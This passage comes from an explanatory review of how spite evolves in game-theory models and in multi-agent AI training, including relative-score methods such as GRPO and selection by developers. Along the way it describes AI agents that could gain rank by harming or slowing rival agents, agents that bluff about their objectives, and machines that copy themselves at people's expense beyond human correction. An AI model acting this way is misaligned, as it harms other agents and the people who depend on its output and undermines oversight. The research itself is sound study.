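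A similar rule works without genes. In *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations*, Smead and Forber (2019) consider agents that meet the other type with probability *r* and otherwise meet someone at random. If a spiteful act reduces the actor's payoff by *c* and the victim's by *b*, the spiteful type earns more when *r* is greater than *c*/*b*. When nearly all firms produce 4, moving to 5 reduces a firm's payoff by 1 and its rival's by 4, so *r* must be above a quarter.

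This formula uses the same *r* for both types, however rare one of them is, which isn't always possible when agents meet in pairs. If only 1% of firms produce 5, only about 1% of the others can be paired with one of them. Nearly all firms producing 4 therefore earn 16, which no firm producing 5 can match, so a rare spiteful type needs some other way to start spreading.

### Harm that helps a third party

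Spite can also spread by helping bystanders. Patel and colleagues assume a population of fixed size, so bystanders gain whatever the actor and victim lose, which is 5 in the example above. The bystanders are more likely than the victim to carry the actor's gene, so the gene gains copies even though the actor loses offspring.

Among programs, copies can take the role of relatives. Suppose three firms share a market, each producing 3 units and earning 9. Firms A and C run copies of one program, and firm B runs a different one. A can pay 12 to shut B out for a round, which raises the profit on each unit from 3 to 6. A and C then each earn 18 from sales, but A keeps only 6 after paying the 12.

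A has lost 3, B has lost 9 and C has gained 9. A's act is spiteful toward B, but the program that A and C share has gained 6. If A instead chose its victim at random, it would shut out C, its own copy, half the time, and the program would lose 3 on average. Patel and colleagues conclude that spite, by their definition, requires an agent to discriminate between victims and bystanders.

Negative assortment by itself doesn't require any such beneficiary. When two firms meet in a separate market and one produces 5, nobody else's profit changes. The spiteful type does better than the other type only because it suffers less harm.

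### Learning whom to visit

Most models treat the degree of assortment as given. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, it arises from what agents learn about one another. The simulated agents play the Prisoner's Delight, a game in which each player can pay *c* to take *b* from the other. Payoffs are scaled so that *b* and *c* add up to 1. With *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.2, they are:

| | Meets a social agent | Meets a spiteful agent |
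|---|---|---|
| **Social agent** | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Spiteful agent** | 0.8 | 0 |

Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by leaving the other alone.

Every round, each agent visits one other agent, and the two play the game. An agent keeps a weight for every possible host and chooses hosts in proportion to these weights, apart from a 1% chance of choosing at random. After a visit, the visitor adds its payoff to its weight for that host. The host doesn't update its weight for the visitor, and it can't turn a visitor away. All weights shrink by 1% per round, so older payoffs count less.

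In a population of 50, every weight starts at about 0.18. A spiteful agent that visits a social host adds 0.8 to its weight for that host, which raises its chance of returning there from about 2% to 10%. If it visits another spiteful agent, it adds nothing.

The agents change strategy, including whether to be spiteful, mainly by imitation rather than by this kind of learning. In each round, an agent has a 1% chance of considering a change. It then looks at another agent, most likely one it meets often, and copies that agent's strategy if the other agent earned more per meeting in the last round. In 1% of these cases, it picks a strategy at random instead.

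The simulations covered populations of 10 to 50 agents, values of *b* from 2 to 10 times *c*, and learning speeds that differed by a factor of 1,000. They usually ran for a million rounds, with 200 runs per setting, and began with half the agents spiteful. Every population became either uniformly social or uniformly spiteful, and agents in a uniformly spiteful population all earn nothing. Spite took over across the range of population sizes when *b* was large enough compared with *c*, and it could spread reliably from a single spiteful agent.

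Both types learn to visit social agents. A social visitor earns 1 from a social host and 0.2 from a spiteful one, while a spiteful visitor earns 0.8 from a social host and 0 from a spiteful one. Social agents therefore cluster together. Spiteful agents mostly meet social ones because they go where the payoff is highest and hardly anyone visits them, not because they prefer victims as such.

Suppose half the agents are spiteful and all have learned to visit only social hosts. Each round, a social agent visits another social agent and receives, on average, two visitors, one of each type. A spiteful agent visits one social agent and receives no visitors.

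| | Average payoff per meeting with random partners | Average payoff per meeting after learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Social agents** | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| **Spiteful agents** | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Learning helps both types, but it helps the spiteful agents more, enough to put them ahead.

### What imitation adds

Partner learning gives spiteful agents a higher average payoff, but they become more common only if other agents copy them. Imitation without partner learning would favour social behaviour, because social agents earn more when partners are random. Agents would also learn to be social if they chose how to behave by comparing what each action earned them in a given meeting, because harming any partner lowers their own payoff by 0.2.

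Imitation also explains how a single spiteful agent can start the spread. In a simplified version of the model, every agent visits one social host. A lone spiteful agent earns 0.8, which is more than its victim earns on average. The victim visits one social agent and, on average, hosts another, earning 1 each time, but it earns only 0.2 from hosting the spiteful agent, so its average is 0.73. In a population of 50, the other 48 agents earn 1 each.

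The spiteful agent earns less than almost everyone else, but it meets only its victim, who earns even less. It therefore has nobody better to copy, while the victim may copy it. This is the spite effect again, because the agent comparing payoffs is the one that was harmed. The simplified model predicts that spite will spread when 3*b* − *c* is greater than 2, which here means that *b* must be more than three times *c*.

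Average assortment across all 50 agents is slightly positive at this point, at about 0.013, whereas the classic condition would require it to be below −0.25. The average is a poor guide here because the spiteful agent meets only social agents, while most social agents meet only each other.

The result depends on whether agents compare their average earnings per meeting or their total earnings. In the half-and-half example, a social agent has three meetings per round and earns a total of 2.2, while a spiteful agent has one meeting and earns 0.8. Even a visit from a spiteful agent earns its host 0.2. When agents in the simulations copied whoever had the higher total, spite quickly died out. Comparing averages makes sense if each meeting takes up time the agent could have used for something else, but an agent that keeps what it earns should compare totals.

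The spread of spite also depends on how quickly agents forget. When weights shrank by only 0.1% per round, spite did not take over, even when *b* was large and learning was fast. Agents that forget slowly keep visiting social agents that have turned spiteful, so partners don't sort themselves as sharply. In another variant, agents copied strategies in proportion to their success, as in the Moran process. Spite still took over fairly often, but less regularly.

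### Small populations

A small population produces some negative assortment without learning, because no agent can meet itself. A lone spiteful agent among ten can meet only the nine social agents, whereas each social agent can meet eight social agents and the spiteful one. Smead and Forber show that the spiteful type earns more on average if the population has fewer than *b*/*c* + 1 members. For the move from 4 to 5, there must be fewer than five firms.

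Hamilton thought this kind of spite would matter little in evolution because it would drive such small populations to extinction. To test his argument, Smead and Forber simulated populations whose size could change. An agent's chance of reproducing in each generation was its average payoff plus 0.1. Its chance of dying was the population size divided by a fixed carrying capacity.

With a carrying capacity of 200, *b* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.01, a social population levels off at about 162 agents, where births balance deaths, and a spiteful one at about 20. Spite is advantageous in populations of fewer than 71, so either type, once established, keeps the population at a size that favours it.

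Smead and Forber found the most spiteful populations at a carrying capacity of 200, among the capacities they tried. With a capacity of 100 or less, spiteful populations tended to die out, as Hamilton had expected. At 400, social behaviour usually prevailed.

*Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (Heydon, 2023) discusses how making social behaviour more rewarding can also help spite, because it gives spiteful agents more to destroy. The same pair had analysed this effect earlier. With a cost of 0.05, for example, spite is advantageous in populations smaller than 7 when *b* is 0.3, and smaller than 15 when *b* is 0.7.

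Patel and colleagues would call this harm selfish because the actor gains from the reduced competition. Krupp, whose classification excludes later changes in competition, would call it spiteful.

Smead and Forber also tried *conditional spite*, which harms only agents of a different type. If agents recognise types perfectly, conditionally spiteful agents treat one another well but harm everyone else. With *b* at 0.7, this strategy took over in at least 89% of runs at every cost and carrying capacity tested.

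Perfect recognition is a strong assumption, so Smead and Forber replaced it with two signals that had no built-in meaning. Each strategy specified which signal to send and how to respond to each signal. Strategies that harmed only senders of the other signal made up on average 42% of the population when harming another agent reduced the harmer's own payoff by 0.1, 62% when the reduction was 0.05, and 51% when it was 0.01. When all agents send the same signal, these strategies cause no harm, so random drift can make them common.

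### Spite and fair offers

In the ultimatum game, a responder can reject a proposer's offer and leave both with nothing. Responders who care only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer has no reason to offer them much.

*The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) studies a version of the ultimatum game in which the proposer can either split the sum evenly or keep 90%. Each agent plays both roles, and its strategy fixes which offer it makes and whether it accepts unfair offers. Of the four possible strategies, one makes unfair offers and accepts them. Another makes unfair offers but rejects them, and Forber and Smead call this one spiteful. The other two make fair offers and differ in whether they accept unfair ones.

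When a responder rejects an unfair offer, the responder loses 0.1 and the proposer loses 0.9. The spiteful strategy can therefore invade a population where everyone makes and accepts unfair offers if *r* is above 1/9. It gains no such advantage over proposers who make fair offers, because both sides would lose 0.5 if the responder rejected an even split. Fair offers can spread because they give spiteful agents less to exploit.

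Forber and Smead simulated 10,000 populations from random starting points for each value of *r*, letting strategies grow in proportion to their payoffs.

| *r* | Populations that end up making and accepting only unfair offers | Fair offers overall | Fair offers when strategies occasionally mutate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 34% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 61% | 47% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 44% | 27% |

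At *r* = 0.15 without mutation, 73% of populations settle at a mixture of about 54% spiteful agents and 46% agents that make fair offers and accept anything. The spiteful agents keep making unfair offers and rejecting one another's. Spite supports some fairness here, but the average payoff is about 0.76, compared with 1 when everyone makes and accepts unfair offers.

The stable mixture follows from the payoffs and the value of *r*, which Forber and Smead set. They point out that *r* could change over time if agents choose their partners, so their result doesn't show that agents that learn whom to visit would also end up making fair offers.

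### Prejudice in place of partner choice

Agents can also direct harm at the other type without choosing whom they meet. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, add prejudice to an ultimatum game with random partners. Each player offers either 0.5 or 0.1 and demands a minimum of either 0.5 or 0.1 when receiving an offer. Prejudiced players can recognise one another. They raise low offers and reduce high demands when they meet each other, but reduce high offers and raise low demands when they meet unprejudiced players. Offers and demands always stay between 0.1 and 0.5. The size of the adjustment is the strength of the prejudice.

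A spiteful strategy combines a low offer with a high demand. In populations of 100 under strong selection, it is rare when prejudice is weak, but jumps to about half the population when the strength of prejudice reaches 0.2. At that strength, nearly everyone is prejudiced.

The threshold follows from the assumed adjustments. When two prejudiced players with the spiteful strategy meet at a strength of 0.15, each offers 0.25 and demands 0.35, so there is no deal. At 0.25, each offers 0.35 and demands 0.25, so both deals go through. The raised low offer meets the reduced high demand when the strength is at least 0.2, which is half the gap between the original offer of 0.1 and the original demand of 0.5.

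Beyond the threshold, most players with the spiteful strategy therefore don't harm the people they usually meet. In an almost entirely prejudiced population, they accept every offer, just like prejudiced players who make low offers and have low demands. The two strategies then earn the same, which probably explains why each makes up about half of the population. The number of agents disposed to be spiteful toward outsiders jumps at the threshold, but the number of spiteful acts doesn't necessarily jump with it.

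Patra and colleagues report that spite did not rise sharply when players were hostile to outsiders but did not favour their own group. Without that favouritism, spiteful players would keep rejecting one another's offers. In the model, the strategy spreads through selection, but the prejudice and the ability to recognise it are built in from the start.

### When refusing a deal restores a resource

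Spite can also change what is available in the next round. In *Stochastic ultimatum game*, the owner of a renewable resource repeatedly offers a share to someone who can help harvest it. If they agree, they harvest and deplete it. A fast-growing resource recovers by the next round whether or not they agree, but a slow-growing one recovers only if they don't.

Each player responds to the other's last action and can behave differently depending on whether the resource is full or depleted. In the simulations, selection and mutation act on these strategies in separate populations of owners and harvesters. Fair deals were common and spite was relatively rare when the resource grew quickly. When it grew slowly, low offers and refusals prevailed while the resource was depleted. In one common pattern, these refusals gave way to fair deals once the resource had recovered.

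In the model, refusal restores the resource by assumption, and selection can produce strategies that take advantage of this. Suppose a full harvest is worth 1 and a depleted one 0.4. If two players split a depleted harvest evenly in each of two rounds, each gets 0.2 per round, or 0.4 in total. If they fail to agree in the first round, they get nothing in that round, but they can split a full harvest in the second and get 0.5 each.

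Compared with even splits, the refusal is spiteful over one round but benefits both players over two. It is therefore more like punishment that benefits the punisher later than like spite in the Prisoner's Delight, where harming others leaves the population with nothing. An agent that learned from its own payoffs could discover this kind of refusal if it gave enough weight to later rounds.

### From fixed strategies to capable learners

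These models mostly describe how strategies spread, not what a capable agent would learn to do. The agents in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* learn which hosts give high payoffs, but they can't learn to treat one host differently from another. The model also leaves out motives and sophisticated reasoning. In the ultimatum models, selection changes how common each strategy is without any agent working out which one is best. *Stochastic ultimatum game* lets agents react to one another but leaves more advanced learning to future work.

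A learner with more options could hinder the spread of spite by refusing visits from agents that had harmed it, counting its total earnings instead of its average, or noticing that being social earned it more with the same partner. But a learner that recognised individuals could be spiteful only toward some of them, much as the conditional strategies are. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* examines experimentally whether people copy spite.

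An experiment with learning agents should vary partner choice and imitation separately, which gives four groups. Agents would either meet partners at random or learn whom to visit, and they would choose how to behave either by copying successful agents or by comparing what their own actions had earned. If the network model applies to them, spite should spread in the group that both learns whom to visit and copies success, and die out in the other three.

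The agents should start out mostly social, with no reward for harming others, so that any increase in spite has to come from learning. The experimenter would also need to count harmful acts, not just harmful strategies, because a strategy that harms only outsiders causes no harm in a population without outsiders.

Finally, the experiment would have to show that harming others lowers an agent's own earnings, even after others have reacted. In the network model, agents learn to avoid spiteful hosts. If visits lowered a host's earnings, a capable agent might harm its visitors to keep them away, which would be selfish rather than spiteful. To check, the experimenter could copy a trained agent, prevent some copies from harming anyone, and compare the copies' total earnings over many later rounds. The harm is spiteful over that period only if the copies that could not harm anyone earn more.

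## How training and selection can favour agents with a spiteful objective

A developer might train many agents with different objectives, let each choose its own actions, and keep the ones that earn the most. This process can favour an agent that gives up payoff to hurt others over one that simply maximises its own payoff, because other agents may treat the spiteful agent differently once they know its objective.

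Economists study such contests with the *indirect evolutionary approach*. Each agent optimises its own objective, but selection depends only on the payoff it earns. For example, a firm with a spite coefficient of 1/3 chooses its output to maximise its own profit minus a third of its rival's, but its survival depends only on its own profit.

### The stable spite coefficient

Suppose firms from a large population meet in random pairs, and each pair forms a separate market. Each firm can see the other's α, and each produces its best output given what the other produces. Over time, firms with more profitable values of α replace the others.

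To find the value that wins, start with a rival whose spite coefficient is *b*. If the firm produces *q*, the rival's best output is

*r* = (12 − (1 − *b*)*q*) / 2.

As long as *b* is below 1, the rival produces less when the firm produces more. Putting this reply into the firm's profit, *q* × (12 − *q* − *r*), gives

profit = *q* × (6 − (1 + *b*)*q*/2),

which is largest at *q* = 6/(1 + *b*). The firm doesn't have to work this out. A larger α leads it to produce more, so some value of α leads it to exactly this output, and firms with that value earn the most.

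Once a single value of α has taken over, *b* equals α and every firm produces 12/(3 − α). The population is stable if this is also the most profitable output:

12/(3 − α) = 6/(1 + α).

The solution is α = 1/3. Each firm then produces 4.5, makes 3 on each unit and earns 13.5.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton give the general formula in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* and credit it to Alex Possajennikov. In their game, a player who chooses *q* while the other chooses *r* earns *q* × (*m* − *q* + κ*r*), where κ measures how one player's action affects the other. The stable weight on the other's payoff is κ/(2 − κ). The two-firm market has *m* = 12 and κ = −1, so the weight is −1/3, or a spite coefficient of 1/3.

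The firm's own profit depends on both coefficients:

| | Rival has α = 0 | Rival has α = 1/3 | Rival has α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm has α = 0** | 16 | 12.96 | 9 |
| **Firm has α = 1/3** | 17.28 | 13.5 | 8 |
| **Firm has α = 1** | 18 | 12 | 0 |

Against selfish rivals, the most spiteful firm in the table earns the most. But as spiteful firms become common, they meet one another more often, and two firms with α = 1 earn nothing. Against a rival with α = 1/3, no other value of α earns a firm more than 1/3 does. Selection therefore favours moderate spite, and every firm earns 13.5 instead of the 16 it would earn if all firms were selfish.

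Firms with a visible spiteful objective spread because their partners respond by producing less, but firms that always produce 5 would not spread among randomly paired firms that keep producing 4.

### Spite as a commitment

When both firms produce 4.5, each earns 13.50. Either could earn 14.06 by cutting its output to 3.75 if the other kept producing 4.5. Producing 4.5 is therefore a spiteful act, because it lowers the firm's own profit by 0.56 and its rival's by 3.38. But if the firm gave up its spiteful objective and the rival could see this, the rival would expand to 4.8 and the firm would earn only 12.96. The spiteful objective therefore raises the firm's profit, even though producing 4.5 lowers it when the rival's output is held fixed.

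The objective works as a *commitment*. A selfish firm could threaten to produce 6, but its rival would know that the firm would earn more by producing less. A firm with α = 1 prefers to produce 6, so the rival's best option is to produce 3.

The same thing can happen in the ultimatum game. When the players are splitting $10, a responder with a spite coefficient of α rejects any share below 10α/(1 + α), which is $2.50 when α is 1/3 and $5 when α is 1. A selfish proposer who can see α will offer just enough to be accepted, so the spiteful responder gets more money than a selfish one would, without carrying out the threat.

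Two very spiteful agents may have no deal that both prefer to getting nothing. If both have α = 2, the responder will accept no less than $6.67 and the proposer will offer no more than $3.33. No deal is possible whenever the product of their α values is above 1. Spite that wins concessions from selfish agents can therefore leave agents with nothing when it becomes common.

### When selection favours altruism

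In some games, harming a rival makes the rival's response worse for the agent. Suppose two firms make products that people use together, such as printers and ink, and each unit one firm produces raises the other's profit per unit by 0.5. A firm that produces *q* units while the other produces *r* earns *q* × (12 − *q* + *r*/2). If both firms are selfish, each produces 8 units and earns 64.

A firm that also values the other's profit produces more than 8. This makes extra output more profitable for the other firm, so it produces more too, which benefits the first. With κ = 0.5, the stable weight on the other's profit is +1/3, so selection favours altruism. Both firms then produce 9 and earn 67.5, more than if both were selfish.

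More output from one firm makes extra output less worthwhile for the other in the Cournot market (*strategic substitutes*), but more worthwhile in the printer market (*strategic complements*). Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that this difference determines whether selection favours altruism or self-interest. DiGiovanni and colleagues report that Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel later showed that it also helps determine whether altruism or spite evolves in a much more general class of games.

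The rule doesn't depend on whether the agents' actions normally help or hurt each other. If two flatmates both benefit from a clean kitchen and one stops cleaning, the other may clean more. The one who stopped has harmed the other but benefits from the response, so being visibly reluctant to help can be an advantage. If their efforts were complements, the other flatmate would lose interest and clean less too.

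Macé and colleagues give the game of Chicken as an example of substitutes. Two drivers head towards each other, and the more likely one is to keep going, the less the other gains by doing the same. A driver known to like harming others may therefore make the other swerve. In *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov finds that spite is stable for a large range of parameters in games with quadratic payoffs, such as the two-firm market.

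### Hidden objectives

If objectives are hidden, a firm's commitment to spite can't change its rival's behaviour. A firm with α = 1/3 among selfish firms still faces an output of 4. It produces 4.67 and earns 15.56, less than the 16 that each firm earns when both are selfish.

Hidden spite also can't survive once it is common. If every firm has α = 1/3 and produces 4.5, a selfish newcomer can produce 3.75 and earn 14.06 instead of 13.5, because its rival can't see that it is selfish and so doesn't expand. Possajennikov proves that only selfish preferences are stable in his model when players don't know each other's preferences. Macé and colleagues cite Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya for the similar result that selection doesn't favour altruism or spite when preferences are unobserved.

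Spite may still pay if a rival only sometimes recognises the firm's objective. Suppose the firm knows when the rival has recognised it. With α = 1/3, the firm gains 1.28 each time this happens and loses 0.44 each time the rival takes it for a selfish firm, so spite pays if the rival recognises the objective at least 26% of the time. With α = 0.05, about 4% is enough, because a slight increase in output costs the firm almost nothing.

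DiGiovanni and colleagues assume full visibility, arguing that agents who meet repeatedly can learn each other's objectives from their behaviour. They acknowledge that agents also have reasons to mislead. A selfish firm that passes for one with α = 1 makes its rival cut output to 3. It can then produce 4.5 and earn 20.25, whereas a truly spiteful firm would produce 6 and earn 18. If such bluffs become common, rivals have less reason to cut output, even when a firm is truly spiteful.

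### Rivals that don't respond

An agent gains nothing from being spiteful towards a rival that never adjusts its behaviour. Most earlier models left out such rivals because they assumed that every agent chooses its best action given its objective and its opponent. DiGiovanni and colleagues added agents that always take the same action against every opponent.

This means α = 1/3 is no longer special. In a population where every firm has that value, a firm that always produces 4.5 earns the same 13.5, so selection doesn't eliminate it. A population of firms that always produce 4 is equally stable, since selfish firms that respond to their rivals can at most earn the same.

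Working out a best reply also takes more computation than repeating one output. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if this extra computation reduces a firm's payoff by any amount, the only stable strategy in a single game is always to produce the Cournot output. Firms that always produce 4.5 would replace firms that reach 4.5 by optimising a spiteful objective, because they avoid the extra computation. But against a fixed output of 4.5, a firm does better by producing less, and spite no longer gives an advantage.

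An agent that plays many games can use a separate fixed action for each one or a single objective for all of them. If learning and storing actions is demanding enough, the objective requires fewer resources. DiGiovanni and colleagues tested this with simulated populations of 10 agents, which played two versions of the game with different values of κ over 30 rounds. In each round, an agent usually switched to the best strategy against a randomly chosen member of the population, but occasionally switched to a random strategy.

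Populations evolved spiteful objectives when one game had a strongly negative κ and the other a κ close to zero. They became more spiteful as κ became more negative, though for κ between −0.1 and 0.1 the weight on the other agent's payoff stayed near zero. With κ at −0.75 in one game and 0.05 in the other, agents that met the harmful game about 10% of the time became roughly as spiteful as agents that met it far more often.

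An even mixture of games with κ = −0.5 and κ = 0.5 produced some altruism. When κ was −0.5 in 90% of the games, objectives that gave weight to the other player's payoff left the population with nearly the lowest total payoff in those simulations.

These results depend heavily on the penalties assumed for storing numbers and for optimising. The researchers set the penalty for each extra stored number at about the lowest level that made populations settle on optimising agents almost every time, which was 100 to 200 times the penalty for optimising. They accept that this may look unrealistically large, but argue that an agent incurs the penalty for a general ability to optimise only once, while the penalties for learning and recognising special cases keep adding up.

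Complexity also helps answer another objection to the claim that spite can be stable. Suppose every firm has α = 1/3 and produces 4.5. A newcomer could produce 4.5 against these firms, earning 13.5, and 3 against its own kind, earning 18. Firms of this type would take over. Game theorists call this a "secret handshake", and Dekel and colleagues used it to show that stable strategies must be efficient if agents can have any objective and can see one another's objectives. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a newcomer with two modes of behaviour is more complex and would be penalised for it. They prove that this penalty keeps such newcomers out of a population that always plays the Cournot output in a single game, but only conjecture that something similar holds across several games.

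### Ranking agents against one another

Selection on relative payoff can favour spite even if the rival does not react to it. Suppose a developer runs two programs in the same market and keeps the one with the higher profit. A program with α = 1 always produces 6, so it never earns less than its rival. This objective is stable whether or not the rival can see it.

| | Stable α if objectives are visible | Stable α if objectives are hidden |
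|---|---|---|
| **Selection on own profit in a large population** | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Selection on the lead over a rival in the same market** | 1 | 1 |

Ranking rewards harm only if the ranked agents can affect each other's scores. Suppose the developer instead runs the two programs in separate markets, each against a fixed rival that produces 4. A program that produces 5 earns 15 and ranks below a program that produces 4 and earns 16. Producing 5 still harms the rival, but this doesn't improve the program's rank because the rival isn't in the ranking.

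Many tournaments fall between these cases. Suppose ten programs each play every other program once, and the developer adds up their profits. A program that produces 4 + *x* in all its matches, while the others produce 4, loses 9*x*² in total. Each rival loses 4*x*, because it meets the spiteful program only once. The spiteful program therefore finishes first if *x* is between 0 and 0.44, so a small amount of spite can still win the tournament, as Schaffer's stability condition would suggest.

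A program that can tell its opponents apart could do more harm while giving up fewer points. Suppose two programs are far ahead of the rest and meet in the last match, with one trailing the other by 2 points. The trailing program finishes second if both produce 4, but if it produces 5 instead, it earns 15 points to its rival's 12 and finishes first by 1. It has no reason to harm the other programs, because they are too far behind to catch it.

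### Relative scores in language-model training

Developers also use relative scores to train language models. In a common method called GRPO, a model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training reinforces what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. An attempt gets a better relative score when the others fail, but the model normally can't use one attempt to make the others fail.

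*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to teams of language-model agents that search for information and exchange messages. Eight teams attempt each problem independently, each with its own message board. A team's relative score is its reward minus the average of the eight teams' rewards, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Every member of a team receives the same score, so an agent gains nothing by making a teammate fail, and it can't interfere with the other seven teams.

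The same formula can discourage or encourage spite in the Cournot market. Suppose eight copies of a program each play in a separate market against a rival that always produces 4. Seven copies produce 4 and earn 16, and one produces 5 and earns 15. The copy that produced 5 gets a relative score of about −2.6, so training makes that output less likely.

Suppose the formula compares two firms in the same market. The firm that produces 5 earns 15 and the other earns 12, so their relative scores are +1 and −1. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a narrower lead would give the same scores, so the firms would in effect be training on a win-or-lose reward.

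Whether attempts are independent depends on the whole set-up, including the hardware. In Jha and colleagues' work, the agents on a team share a server, and a few agents with long outputs could keep the others waiting, so the researchers split generation into short requests. If rival attempts shared a server and had a deadline, an agent could improve its relative score by slowing the other attempts down.

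Jha and colleagues also trained agents that could exchange messages but were rewarded only for their own success. They report that this created a social dilemma that undermined cooperation. Such agents have little reason to help their teammates, but also no reason to give up reward to harm them. Rewarding interacting agents individually can therefore make them selfish without making them spiteful.

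Ranking teams that interact could produce agents that are loyal to their own team and spiteful towards others. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict*, apply Schaffer's version of evolutionary stability to a conflict between two groups. They find that evolution can favour altruism within one's own group combined with spite towards the other. Agents that share a team reward have no reason to harm their teammates, but they would still have a reason to harm a competing team in the same environment.

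### Pressures outside the training run

Selection continues after training. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, compare training to the development of a single organism, and the later choices of developers, customers and regulators to natural selection. These choices affect which models people copy, use or ban. A company that picks a negotiating agent by how often it beats other agents is ranking agents that interact, even if their original training involved no such ranking.

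Hammond and colleagues consider it plausible that competition could select for vengefulness, aggression and spite towards outsiders in AI systems, as it may have done in humans. They say this could happen if developers select systems on their performance relative to others, or give them directly opposed goals, such as control of the same limited resource. Only the first condition necessarily involves comparing agents. Two agents that want the same resource may harm each other just because each gains from having more of it.

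In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude models cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. Cooperation among GPT-4 models started at about 70% and declined, and among Gemini models it was often below 60%. The experiment used 2024 models and measured cooperation, not willingness to give up reward to harm others, but the results suggest that the effect of selection depends on the dispositions agents start with.

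Hammond and colleagues list questions that are still largely unanswered, including whether agents trained on relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents trained on absolute performance.

### Experiments that select objectives

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment in which selection shaped the objectives of learning agents. The agents played Harvest and Cleanup, the apple-picking games in which Hughes and colleagues had tested envy and guilt. Players in these games can fine one another, but lose some reward themselves when they do. Each agent learned from its apples and fines plus an internal reward, which a small neural network calculated from what all the players had recently earned or expected to earn. Selection acted on the network's weights, so agents could evolve to like or dislike one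 another's success.

When each agent had its own reward network and selection depended on its own score, the agents stayed largely selfish. With random partners, they did no better in Cleanup than agents without reward networks, which ended up earning nothing, and only moderately better in Harvest.

Groups did much better when all five players shared a reward network that was selected by the group's total score. They matched the results of the inequity-averse agents that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand. In Cleanup, the evolved network seems to have rewarded agents simply because others were rewarded. In Harvest, the network was more complex, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from taking too many apples.

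In Harvest, agents with individually selected networks fined one another more often than agents whose shared network responded to recent rewards. This fits the idea that selecting individuals on their own scores can favour objectives that lead agents to give up reward to harm others. It isn't clear evidence of spite, because the fined agent might have learned to leave more apples for the agent that fined it. Wang and colleagues didn't report whether the individual networks gave negative weight to others' rewards.

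Relative selection gave spite little advantage in this set-up. The population had 50 agents and only five played at a time, so an agent met any particular competitor in about 8% of its games. Imposing a fine therefore did little to improve an agent's standing in the whole population.

### Selecting learning rules

Selection can also favour learning rules that take the other player's payoff into account, at least when players have long enough to learn before it acts. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compares two rules for repeated two-player games. A selfish learner tries small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. A "fairness-mediated team learner" usually keeps changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when their payoffs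 are far apart.

The rules were tested in a game where a player can give up 1 point to give the other player 2. Two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6% of runs. When just one of them was a team learner, most pairs ended up cooperating. The team learner occasionally cooperated even when its opponent did not, and it moved towards strategies that rewarded the opponent for cooperating. Eventually, cooperation became the selfish learner's best choice too.

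McAvoy and colleagues then let the more successful learning rule spread. When selection acted after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won. When it acted after about 60, team learning could take over even if only one learner in a thousand used it at first. Selfish learning did less badly in games where two selfish learners tend to reach an efficient outcome, including some where the players do best by taking turns.

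A concern for fairness can lead to spiteful acts. Like an envious firm, a team learner focused on fairness would match a rival's move from 4 to 5, because this closes the gap. In McAvoy and colleagues' simulations, pursuing only fairness led to equal but low payoffs, and selfish learners exploited those that pursued only the total payoff. Team learning succeeded by combining the two objectives.

People seem to learn in a partly similar way. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against one of two types of program. One was generous, and the other was extortionate, taking a larger share of the gains. People earned the most against either type by always cooperating. Cooperation started at about 31% and rose to 85% against the generous program, but only to 33% against the extortionate one. Refusing to cooperate lowered both the person's earnings and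 the program's, so the refusals were spiteful in terms of payoffs.

These simulations compared team learning with selfishness and a few variants. They show that selection on long-run payoff need not favour selfish learning, but not whether it would favour generalised spite, because none of the learners always valued the other's loss.

### Harm without a spiteful objective

Selection may also favour AI systems that do great harm without sacrificing anything. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines produce consumer goods and copies of themselves. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, but its software determines how its output is divided. An efficient machine makes one copy to replace itself and otherwise produces consumer goods.

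If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can stop faulty machines from spreading, because a machine that makes too many copies sells for a low price and firms give it less electricity. If buyers can't tell machines apart, a machine that makes 1.01 copies on average receives as much electricity as one that makes 1. After 100 generations, it has about 2.7 descendants for every one left by an efficient machine.

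Ely and Szentes prove that even when information is only slightly imperfect, the only stable outcome is still an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. This happens because, as an increase in copying gets smaller, the market's ability to penalise it shrinks much faster than the advantage it gives the machine.

Hammond and colleagues cite this work when they discuss how competition might favour conflict-prone dispositions. But the machines in the model are not spiteful, because they gain copies by taking resources from consumer goods, and people's loss is a by-product. A machine that gave up copies of itself just to reduce human consumption would spread more slowly.

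The model also assumes that machines copy their own software and that people can't correct it. *The Selfish Machine* argues that developers with foresight may instead select for docility and obedience, even in a ruthless market. It accepts that AI systems reproducing and competing without human supervision could be a grave danger. The argument also applies to spite, since developers can keep the highest-ranked agent or discard it if they notice that it wins by harming others.

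### Four routes to a spiteful objective

Macé and colleagues identify four ways training might give an AI system a spiteful objective. Spite might be useful as a commitment, be a good rule of thumb for scoring highly, be learned from human examples, or result from training that generalises badly.

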